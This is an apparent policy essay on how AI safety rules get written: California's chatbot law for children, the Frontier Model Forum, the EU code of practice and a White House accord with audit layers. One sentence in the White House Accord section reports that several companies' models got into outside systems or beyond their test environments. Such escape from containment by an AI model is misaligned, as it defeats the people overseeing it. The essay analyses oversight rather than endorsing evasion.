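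Other conditions are harder to arrange. H&M's signature mattered because it was the largest buyer, and its competitors could no longer argue that no serious company would accept binding arbitration. The hazards were easy to verify, since an engineer can establish whether a fire exit is locked or a column is overloaded, and a company cannot plausibly defend either. The Accord did not try to settle wages, on which companies and unions disagreed far more. The brands were also promising to discipline other companies, which paid for most of the repairs, while the brands' own main expense was a capped fee.

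The Accord's extension to Pakistan suggests that unions do not need a new disaster for each extension. Brands had already accepted the obligations, paid for an inspectorate and seen that lawsuits were rare, so covering another country was a smaller step. But it took a disaster to secure the original agreement, which has stayed within the same industry.

An AI developer that signed a similar contract would be restricting its own products and paying for its own repairs, which is much more than the Accord required of H&M. The closer equivalent would be an agreement among large customers, such as governments, banks and hospital groups, to buy only from developers that admit independent inspectors and fix the problems the inspectors find. To have the power that the unions used in 2016, civil society groups would need to be parties to the agreement and have money for lawyers. Inspectors would also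 need to identify hazards as reliably as they identify a locked exit, and no test that reliable yet exists for many risks of advanced AI.

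## OpenAI, Common Sense Media and California's rules on chatbots for children

The unions in Bangladesh had drafted an agreement before the disaster that made companies willing to sign it. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews films, games and apps for parents, was in a similar position in late 2025. It had proposed a ballot measure on AI chatbots, which Californians could have voted into law without the companies' agreement. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, filed a competing measure, and the two organisations merged their proposals in January 2026. The merged measure never reached the ballot, but legislators used it as a starting point for a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September.

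### A veto and two ballot measures

Common Sense Media had first sought rules through the legislature, where it sponsored AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The bill would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit conversations. California law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like answers and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition covers general assistants like ChatGPT as well as apps sold as virtual friends.

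The Senate significantly narrowed the bill and removed several provisions that had raised opposition, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025). Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies still opposed it, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety* reported, and Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He wrote that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of chatbots. This worry was reasonable because no developer can guarantee that a chatbot will never give a harmful answer, so a cautious company might have shut out everyone under 18.

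Newsom promised to work on another bill in 2026. The month he made that promise, he signed a milder bill, SB 243 by Senator Steve Padilla, which requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children to take breaks. Bauer-Kahan blamed her bill's defeat on the industry. Her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) complained that less than a day after the defeat, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults.

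In California, anyone who collects enough signatures can put a proposed law to the voters without the agreement of the legislature or the governor. Common Sense Media filed such a measure on chatbots for children, and OpenAI then filed its own, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in December. On 9 January 2026, only weeks after OpenAI filed, the two organisations dropped their measures in favour of a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

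According to Common Sense Media (2026), which says it wrote the merged text, companies would have had to:

- use technology to establish which users were children
- prevent chatbots from fostering emotional dependence or simulating romance with them
- give parents control over their children's use
- stop advertising targeted at children.

KQED also described annual audits and enforcement by the state's attorney general.

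### What each side gained from the merger

Common Sense Media gained a public commitment from OpenAI, which had just helped to defeat its bill. It also avoided a campaign against a much richer opponent, where voters might have rejected both of two similar measures. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, called the compromise "the strongest youth AI safety measure in the nation's history", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026). AB 1064 had a stricter central rule, so Steyer's claim makes most sense as a comparison with rules that had some chance of taking effect. That was a fair defence of the deal after the veto, with no federal rules in prospect.

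OpenAI removed the risk that voters would approve a measure it had not helped write. It also gained the support of one of the best-known American groups on children and technology. LAist reported that some advocates guessed the company feared a ban like Australia's, which keeps children under 16 off social media.

A critic quoted by LAist suggested another motive. Once voters approve a measure like this one, the legislature needs a two-thirds majority to change it, so rules that suited OpenAI in 2026 might have been hard to tighten as the technology changed. The requirement would have been less of an obstacle to popular changes than he feared, since the legislature later passed its own chatbot law by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, where two-thirds is 54 votes. It would have been more of an obstacle to changing details that companies lobbied hard over, such as the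 damages a family can claim.

In Selznick's terms, the merger was closer to informal than to formal co-optation. Common Sense Media could have gone to the voters without OpenAI, so the company had to negotiate over the text and could not just offer the group a seat. OpenAI therefore made real concessions, although critics thought they were too small.

### The objections

In March a coalition of child safety, civil society and technology policy groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. The critics included Encode, which campaigns on AI policy, the Center for Humane Technology and the privacy group EPIC. EPIC (2026) argued that the measure defined harm too narrowly, limited families' ability to sue, and set a precedent for companies to write the rules that govern them.

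The definition of harm determines which risks a company has to look for. Suppose a 15-year-old girl stops seeing friends and spends every evening confiding in a chatbot. If "harm" means only physical injury, the company doesn't have to test for this, and her parents may have no claim. The law that California eventually passed covers severe and foreseeable psychological harm. Business groups objected to that part, saying it was nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much in development and resilience.

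OpenAI also had a direct interest in the rules on lawsuits. At least seven families had by then sued it over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, according to EPIC. Children Now, a Californian advocacy group, found "numerous loopholes, partial protections, and serious limitations" on enforcement in the measure. Children Now later supported a bill that shared the measure's framework, so its criticism is stronger evidence than a general suspicion of OpenAI's motives.

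Common Sense Media's best answer to the complaint about process is that it wrote the text itself, but the other groups could only sign on, oppose the text or stay silent. If it had been a bill in the legislature, they could have asked for amendments at public hearings.

The critics probably helped to stop the measure, but mainly through meetings with Common Sense Media in February rather than the March letter. Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, an encyclopedia entry based on reporting by *The San Francisco Standard*, says that the sponsors put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature after those meetings. The letter's request for a complete withdrawal also suggests that the measure was already on hold.

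### The coalition and its funder

A separate dispute concerned how OpenAI recruited supporters. The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, whose name was almost identical to the measure's, went public on 17 March to support the effort in the legislature. Three OpenAI lawyers had set it up as a political committee on 8 January, the day before the merger, according to a blog summary of the *Standard*'s reporting by Mysterium VPN, a privacy software company.

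OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a figure that IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* attributes to *The Wall Street Journal*. The coalition reportedly got all its money from OpenAI. The $10 million was a pledge, so it does not show how much the coalition spent.

Emails to child safety groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense", according to Mysterium VPN. In March the coalition asked some of the same groups to endorse a list of policy priorities, which the *Standard* called "vague but fairly uncontroversial". The coalition's home page and membership page did not mention OpenAI, and IBTimes UK reports that the coalition did not disclose its main funder in its outreach.

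Two of the 14 listed members resigned after learning about the money. Futurism reported that the head of Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, had declined to join. The leader of one non-profit told the *Standard* that the episode left "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

In OpenAI's defence, its support for the measure had been public since 9 January, and a group that followed the subject closely could have guessed who was behind a coalition with that name. Twelve of the 14 members stayed on the list, perhaps because they already knew or because they agreed with the priorities. But a small charity that gets a friendly email about children's safety should not have to investigate the sender, and the emails named the partner such charities were most likely to trust.

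The coalition was closer to co-optation than the merger was. To get Common Sense Media's name in January, OpenAI had to accept rules it had not proposed. The coalition's members lent their names to priorities that OpenAI could easily accept, and they got little in return. OpenAI also used the credibility it had gained from the merger to recruit them. A group that negotiates with a company should therefore ask for control over both the text and how the company uses the group's name with third parties.

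### From the measure to Adam's Law

Legislators worked on two parallel bills, SB 1119 by Padilla and AB 2023 by Bauer-Kahan and her colleague Buffy Wicks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) says that the bills "seek to build on the framework proposed in the initiative". Both houses had passed SB 1119 by the end of August, with all three legislators as its authors. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Newsom signed it on 10 September with OpenAI's support. It is officially called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents called the law "a serious and much needed step forward".

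AB 1064, the vetoed bill, would have regulated chatbots based on what they were foreseeably capable of doing. The new law, Adam's Law, instead allows a company to offer a chatbot to children if it takes reasonable measures to prevent the listed harms. If a chatbot encourages a child to drink alcohol, that alone does not break the law, so the family has to show that the company's precautions were inadequate.

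The table compares the merged measure with two versions of SB 1119. The April version comes from the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2026) and the final one from the enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) publishes.

| | Merged measure, January | SB 1119, April | SB 1119 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Age checks** | Required | Check users' ages or protect everyone as a child | Same |
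| **Audits** | Annual | Annual, once the attorney general has written rules | First by January 2029, then every two years; smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
| **Penalties** | Enforced by the attorney general | Up to $5,000 per negligent violation and $15,000 per intentional one, plus punitive damages | The same maximums for each affected child, without punitive damages |
| **Families' right to sue** | Limited, according to EPIC | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages only, for breaches of the main protections |

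The age check relies on a signal from the user's phone or computer. From 2027, a parent who sets up a device for a child can enter an age bracket, which the device passes on to apps. Families don't have to upload identity documents, but the check depends on parents setting up the device correctly.

A company that intentionally broke one rule for 10,000 children could still owe up to $150 million in penalties. But only public prosecutors can seek these penalties, so their deterrent effect depends on how willing prosecutors are to bring cases.

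Adam's Law lets families sue over failures in crisis support, default settings, notices that the chatbot is an AI, and measures against harmful answers. It does not let them sue over a skipped risk assessment, a failure to check a child's age or the sale of a child's data. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress, and financial harm only above $1,000. Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation could claim at least $1,000. Adam's Law replaces the duties towards children in SB 243, so families relying on the new duties have to prove their losses. It does not affect their rights under other laws, so they can still bring wrongful death claims against OpenAI.

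### What companies and campaigners won over the summer

In July, industry groups said they opposed the bill unless it was amended, and they got much of what they wanted. Lawmakers removed punitive damages and made audits less frequent. Companies now have to assess risks before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, instead of every year. The final law also omits a general duty, included in an intermediate draft, to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk to minors.

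The attorney general lost some oversight too. Under the April text, auditors' full reports would have gone to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report and given researchers access to anonymised data. Under the final law, the company sends the attorney general a summary, and officials can request the full report "for cause". The public sees only a high-level summary that the company posts. Companies may choose and pay their own auditors, much as fisheries and timber companies hire their own certifiers.

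The law contains two versions of its audit section, and AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, determines which one applies. One version forbids payments that depend on the audit's result, but both have the same dates and exemption.

Under the final law, a company whose chatbot detects a threat of self-harm can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It has to notify parents, where practicable, once it knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. The April text required notice within 12 hours for a much wider range of risks. Some press reports make the final law sound stricter than it is. Lecher, for example, writes that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

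Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, negotiated an exemption from the bill. A company that bars children must still check ages or treat everyone as a child, and publish how it does so.

Campaigners also won changes. In July a teachers' union asked for a clear ban on chatbots simulating intimacy or friendship with children. Parent Collective and a children's advocacy institute at the University of San Diego wanted language from a New York bill that drew on AB 1064. The final law requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special relationship or encouraging the child to rely on it emotionally. None of these was in the July committee's list of banned behaviour. The law does not ban simulated friendship as such, but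 it covers much of what the groups feared about it.

The default limits on notifications also became stricter. The earlier bill would have blocked notifications at night and during school hours, while the final law turns them off at all times unless a parent changes the setting. Even the less frequent audits had some support outside industry, because Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, had recommended one every two years.

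One change to the bill matches a specific interest of OpenAI's. The June version would have deleted children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. Under the final law, memory is still off by default, except for users aged 16 and 17 if the company adds safeguards. In its letter supporting the bill, OpenAI (2026) praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory", which it said helps ChatGPT to recognise worrying patterns. Memory may do that, but it also makes a chatbot more useful and harder to leave.

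An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the negotiations. The legislators who wrote the bill said that they had worked with families and children's advocates throughout. Altman reportedly tried to reach Newsom before the final vote, although a person familiar with the matter told Gizmodo (*Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*) that the two did not speak directly that week. No public evidence ties any particular amendment to OpenAI.

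### How much credit the partnership deserves

OpenAI and Senator Steve Padilla's office each describe the bill's origins in a way that favours their own work. OpenAI told Newsom that the bill built on measures it had advanced, including its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act". *A Victory for Children*, from Padilla's office, credits SB 243 and AB 1064 and does not mention that ballot measure.

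The Assembly committee's statement is the most useful evidence because the committee's chair, Bauer-Kahan, wrote AB 1064 and had little reason to praise a deal between that bill's sponsor and one of its opponents. Her committee nevertheless described the merged measure as the framework for the new bills. It may have done so for tactical reasons, since a framework that OpenAI had already endorsed would be easier to get past a governor who had vetoed the last bill. The statement also predates the summer's changes to the bill, several of which moved it closer to AB 1064.

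California would probably have passed some law on chatbots in 2026 without the partnership. Newsom had promised one, and 42 state attorneys general had written to AI companies in December 2025 asking for safeguards including independent audits and child safety assessments. The main ideas in the law therefore predated the merged measure, but the measure put them into a single text that a major developer had accepted.

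That acceptance may have been the partnership's largest contribution. In 2025 OpenAI supported efforts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and its president, Greg Brockman, gave tens of millions of dollars to a political group with the same aim, according to Forlini. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking a governor to sign a state law. After publicly backing age checks and audits in January, it could not easily have called the same requirements unworkable. The lawsuits and the public reaction to Adam Raine's death may have changed its position anyway, so it is uncertain how much the merger contributed.

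The partnership does not seem to have silenced Common Sense Media. In July the committee listed the group as a supporter of a bill that included punitive damages and annual audits. OpenAI was not on the list, and it announced its support only days before the final vote, after both provisions had been removed. If the non-profit had been acting for the company, it would probably also have withheld its support until then.

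Outside groups also needed Common Sense Media less than they might have expected. Children Now and Encode opposed the January deal but supported the bill that grew out of it, while asking for a stronger one. They won a right to sue that they thought the ballot measure had limited. They had leverage because the legislators carrying the bill wanted their support and had to answer their objections in public. If no bill had been under way, they could have stopped the ballot measure and still had only SB 243.

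It is too early to judge whether companies' conduct has changed, since most of the duties start in July 2027. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, with stronger default protections for users aged 13 to 17 and notifications to parents in high-risk situations. Its published rules also forbid the model from engaging in romance with teenagers. These features match parts of the law, but OpenAI launched the product two weeks before the vote and could equally have been responding to the lawsuits.

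In its letter, OpenAI lists seven requirements it supports. The list omits families' right to sue and the default limit of two hours a day. OpenAI also writes that implementation will bring "opportunities to improve key provisions". The legislature can amend this law by an ordinary majority. Critics disliked the ballot measure's two-thirds rule, which would have made its protections harder to strengthen but also harder to weaken.

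## AI safety rules written with little or no civil society vote

OpenAI negotiated with Common Sense Media in California because voters could have passed a law without the company's consent. Companies have rarely faced such a threat when writing rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They have written these rules among themselves or with the White House, while independent experts wrote Europe's. Civil society groups took part in the European process but had no vote in any of the three processes.

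### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Only companies that develop frontier models can be members. At the launch, the founders promised an advisory board with people from varied backgrounds and said they would consult civil society groups about the Forum's design, but they kept the decisions to themselves. Four of the six companies had earlier helped to found the Partnership on AI, which includes civil society groups, but they chose a company-only body for frontier safety.

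The Forum's staff and its members' specialists write guidance on subjects such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the Forum publishes much of it. In 2025 the members also agreed to tell each other privately about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum does not audit anyone or require members to follow its guidance.

There are good reasons to keep some of this closed. If one company discovers a prompt that gets several firms' models to explain how to make a nerve agent, it should warn its competitors before anyone else hears of it. The American policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that competitors who exchange safety information directly also risk breaking antitrust law. They therefore need an intermediary. Neither argument applies to the Forum's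 general guidance, for example on what a company's safety policy should contain. A biosecurity charity or a trade union could comment on that without learning anything dangerous.

The Forum cannot co-opt its critics in Selznick's sense, because none of them has a place in it. This gives company-only bodies a modest advantage, since a legislator who reads a Forum report knows whose views it contains. An understaffed regulator may still adopt the Forum's guidance because nobody else has written anything as detailed.

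### The European code of practice

The Partnership on AI was one of many organisations that commented on the EU's voluntary code of practice, which details duties in the AI Act. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the working groups, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned that humans could lose control of advanced AI. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025.

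Participants could attend meetings and comment on drafts, but did not vote on the text. The experts decided what to change, and the Commission and a board of national officials then judged whether the result was adequate.

Model providers also had their own workshops with the experts. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access. They said civil society groups were mostly limited to crowded online meetings, where participants could upvote each other's questions.

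The Commission had announced the workshops before drafting began. It described the providers as the code's main addressees and promised to give all participants the minutes. This is a reasonable defense of the workshops for some subjects, because only the companies know how they test an unreleased model, but it is weaker on whether discrimination belongs in the list of serious risks, where providers have no special knowledge.

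The providers' other advantage was that the Commission wanted their signatures. A voluntary code that no large developer signed would have been a public failure, so a company could hint that it would stay out unless the experts removed a clause. Civil society groups had nothing comparable to withhold. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, walked out of the talks before the experts finished, and the drafting went on without it. But the AI Act limited the companies' leverage, because a provider that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still obey the law and show its compliance in some other way.

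### What the groups asked for and what they got

The most contested request concerned fundamental rights. The early drafts required providers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved this risk to a list of those they could choose to consider. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act.

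The final text requires providers to assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Providers must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but they decide whether any such risk is serious enough to assess in full. This gives fundamental rights slightly more weight than the third draft did, but much less than the rights groups wanted.

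The groups did better on outside testing. Providers of the most powerful models must have independent evaluators examine them, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The provider chooses the evaluators and would normally pay them. Providers must also promise not to retaliate against employees who report serious risks to the authorities.

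Civil society groups got little on the publication of safety reports. Providers send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office, and the public gets summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. A group that wants to check a company's reasoning may therefore have to rely on officials who have seen the full report.

These results suggest that groups worried about catastrophic risks got more from the code than groups worried about discrimination or press freedom. This may be due less to lobbying than to the experts, several of whom had worked on catastrophic risks. Either way, civil society groups did not share a single set of demands, so an official could truthfully say that the code reflected civil society's advice while half of the groups felt ignored.

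In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, whereas the Act contains relatively little on misuse. They also warn that the discretion left to providers and industry's role in setting standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents, which are systems that act on their own to pursue complex goals.

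However, the AI Office, a regulator, backs the code. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and seek fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, not the code.

### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Before the signing, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had got into outside systems or beyond their test environments. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

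The Accord describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

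The text gave no dates, but in early December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees only "aim" to meet by then. Stan mentions only the companies and officials at the meeting.

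The companies will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before the standards exist. An auditor could help write the standards during that month, but it would then be checking its own work. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could sign a contract on December 31, meet its commitment and receive no findings for a year.

In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) notes that the Accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but the definitions are still missing. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating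 them, so even a well-chosen auditor may struggle.

None of the four layers requires the companies to publish what the auditors find. The Accord adds no regulatory requirements either, and Trump called it "morally binding". But in October the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The government buys AI and controls its export, so it has informal ways to punish a company, though outsiders cannot predict when it would use them.

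Signatories and the president's advisers describe the Accord's reach differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. The Accord's text leaves room for later laws, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, expects the country to stick to self-regulation for now.

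Earlier promises give some idea of what to expect. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept eight commitments from 2023. The average score was just over half the available points, and it was 17% for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. A company that kept its commitments could still score low if it published little evidence. The new commitments are easier to check in one respect, because anyone can ask each company on 1 January for the name of its auditor.

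### The three processes compared

| | Frontier Model Forum | EU code of practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the rules** | Staff and member companies | Independent experts, after comments from nearly 1,000 participants | The companies, with the administration |
| **Who votes** | Member companies | Nobody; the experts decided and the Commission approved | Nobody; each company commits itself |
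| **Who picks and pays the auditor** | No auditor | The provider, with exceptions to the duty to have one | The company |
| **What the public sees** | Guidance and research | The code, and some summaries of safety reports | The commitments and dates |
| **What follows a breach** | Nothing | Investigation and fines, if the company has also broken the Act | No legal penalty |

The most important difference is in the last row. European officials can ask for the full report and test the model themselves, so they do not have to rely on a lenient evaluator's findings. Under the Accord, the findings go to a committee of the audited company's board.

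The White House also gives the companies public credibility, which the Partnership on AI gets partly from its non-profit members. An official signing ceremony reassures people who know nothing about audits, and the companies did not have to persuade any critics to attend.

### Ball's proposal for licensed private regulators

Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly to frontier AI, and he proposes a system between state regulation and self-regulation. A legislature would allow the government to license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one or none. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would gain protection from tort claims (civil lawsuits over harm) arising from its customers' misuse of its models.

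If a criminal used a certified model to write malware that shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal, who probably has no money, but not the developer. Under Ball's plan, a reckless or deceitful developer would lose this protection from lawsuits, and the government could withdraw the licence of a body that ignored violations.

When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company replied that their son had misused ChatGPT. If a court interpreted misuse that way under Ball's system, a certificate could defeat lawsuits like theirs, which are among the strongest ways families can change a company's conduct.

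Ball wants the private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Competition could raise standards if one body finds a better test and others copy it, or if insurers and large customers insist on the most respected certificate. But the bodies would also compete for clients, and there are so few frontier developers that a body could lose a large share of its income if a harsh finding drove one away.

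Rival forestry certifiers faced a similar temptation, but a stricter label could at least offer better access to demanding buyers. In Ball's system the main reward is legal protection, which is the same whichever body grants it. In a hypothetical case, a developer expects misuse claims to cost $50 million a year. Certification would cost it $30 million in fees and extra safety work with a strict body and $10 million with a lenient one. Either certificate removes the $50 million, so the developer picks the lenient body.

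If there is a 50% chance that the government revokes the lenient body's licence and its clients lose their protection for the year, the lenient certificate has an expected cost of $10 million plus half of $50 million, or $35 million, and the strict one becomes cheaper. With these figures, the strict certificate is cheaper whenever the chance of revocation is above 40%. Ball's safeguards against a race to the bottom therefore depend on officials who are willing to close a private regulator that large companies like. The system is also voluntary, so if every licensed body were strict and the expected claims were small, developers could decline to join.

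Civil society groups would have more bargaining power under this plan than under the Accord because the plan needs a statute. Legislators would have to take away some injured people's right to sue, and in return, the groups could ask for public audit reports or seats on the licensed bodies.

### A lawsuit against five companies

Some groups have gone to court rather than wait to be included. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. All five companies had signed the Accord six weeks earlier. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits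 Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) emphasizes bioweapons and cyberattacks.

The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five such practices, including developing self-improving AI and artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most tasks). The groups also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. This claim supports their right to sue, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sue under this law if it spent resources responding to the practice it is challenging.

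The complaint quotes the companies' executives on how dangerous AI could become. Those warnings helped the companies look responsible when they called for voluntary rules, and may now help show that the companies knew of the danger.

A judge is unlikely to freeze a whole industry under a general business law, and the plaintiffs must show that the practices are unlawful, not just frightening. No court had ruled and no defendant had responded when Bot Mutiny described the case a day after the filing. Even if the groups don't win, they could request internal documents and question executives under oath, provided the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed. Neither the Forum nor the Accord gives outsiders that much access.

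### The statement on Anthropic

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. On 18 November 2026 it published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to its newsletter *AISN #86* (2026).

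The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cite the company's February 2026 decision to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the accusation reached investors as well as customers.

Anthropic is an obvious target because it has traded on its reputation for safety, and a company that never claimed such a reputation would have less to lose. But if critics attack a company that weakened its promise more fiercely than companies that promised nothing, other companies may decide to promise less. The breadth of the list is also a weakness, since it includes people who want AI development to slow down and people who want it to speed up. They can agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its words without agreeing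 on what it should do next.

A month earlier, the same non-profit had described the Accord to its readers in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The newsletter also covered the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. A group can follow a voluntary scheme closely and still put its effort into other work.

### Bargaining without a name to lend

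The two most familiar ways to put pressure on a multi-stakeholder initiative are to resign from it and to withhold endorsement. Civil society groups can do neither with the Forum and the Accord, because they hold no seats and nobody has asked for their endorsement. They also have nothing like the binding arbitration that unions won from clothing brands in Bangladesh.

Civil society groups may have some leverage over the audits. Six companies need auditors by 31 December, and few organisations can test frontier models well. Some of these are non-profits, such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own. They could insist on the right to publish their findings, access to models that the company uses only internally, and payment that does not depend on the result. A company might instead hire a commercial firm that accepts the work without those terms, but an auditor that nobody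 outside the company respects would do little to reassure a regulator or a large customer.

The companies also want things that only legislatures can grant. OpenAI needed a Californian law that it could accept, and any developer that likes Ball's protection from lawsuits would need a statute. The Democrats won back control of Congress in November's elections, and many of them want to regulate AI. If the companies argue that the Accord makes a federal law unnecessary, congressional committees will want to hear from somebody who did not sign it. A group that has spent the winter asking who the auditors are, what they found and who has read their reports would be a useful witness.

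## Evidence across many schemes, and who funds the advocacy groups

The forestry, fishing and clothing schemes are well documented partly because campaigners fought over them, so they may not be typical. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers a wider set of 40 initiatives, including the Forest Stewardship Council, the Marine Stewardship Council, the Fair Labor Association and the Global Network Initiative, and concludes that as a group they have failed to protect human rights.

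### How MSI Integrity examined 40 initiatives

MSI Integrity, a non-profit, began in 2010 as a project of the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. It selected initiatives that had more than one type of stakeholder in their main decision-making body, set standards for members, worked in more than one country and affected human rights. These criteria covered PEFC, SFI and WRAP, which industry started, and schemes that campaigners helped to found. Only one of the 40, the Global Network Initiative, focused on technology. The Partnership on AI is not on the list and would probably not have qualified, because it has no rules that members must follow.

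Over a decade, the researchers interviewed hundreds of people, observed meetings and analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures. They judged the initiatives by design features they considered necessary, though not sufficient, for protecting rights. For this assessment they relied largely on what each initiative published, because they held that a body offering assurances to the public should disclose enough for outsiders to check them. All 40 initiatives had the chance to correct the data.

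The study groups its results under six headings. Some of the figures below come from smaller samples, such as the 20 oldest initiatives.

| Subject | Finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Strong, but declining | At least 16 of 23 national plans on business and human rights refer to such initiatives |
| Participation | Companies keep most of the power | 13% have affected people on their governing body, and none gives them a majority |
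| Standards | Often weak or narrow | One of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives requires a living wage by a fixed date |
| Monitoring | Poor at detecting and stopping abuse | 11 of the 18 that can discipline members list those they have suspended or expelled |
| Remedy | Little help for victims | Almost a third have no complaints procedure, and 7 of the 27 that have one disclose specific outcomes |
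| Impact | Little evidence of benefit | 5 of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effect on affected people in the previous five years |

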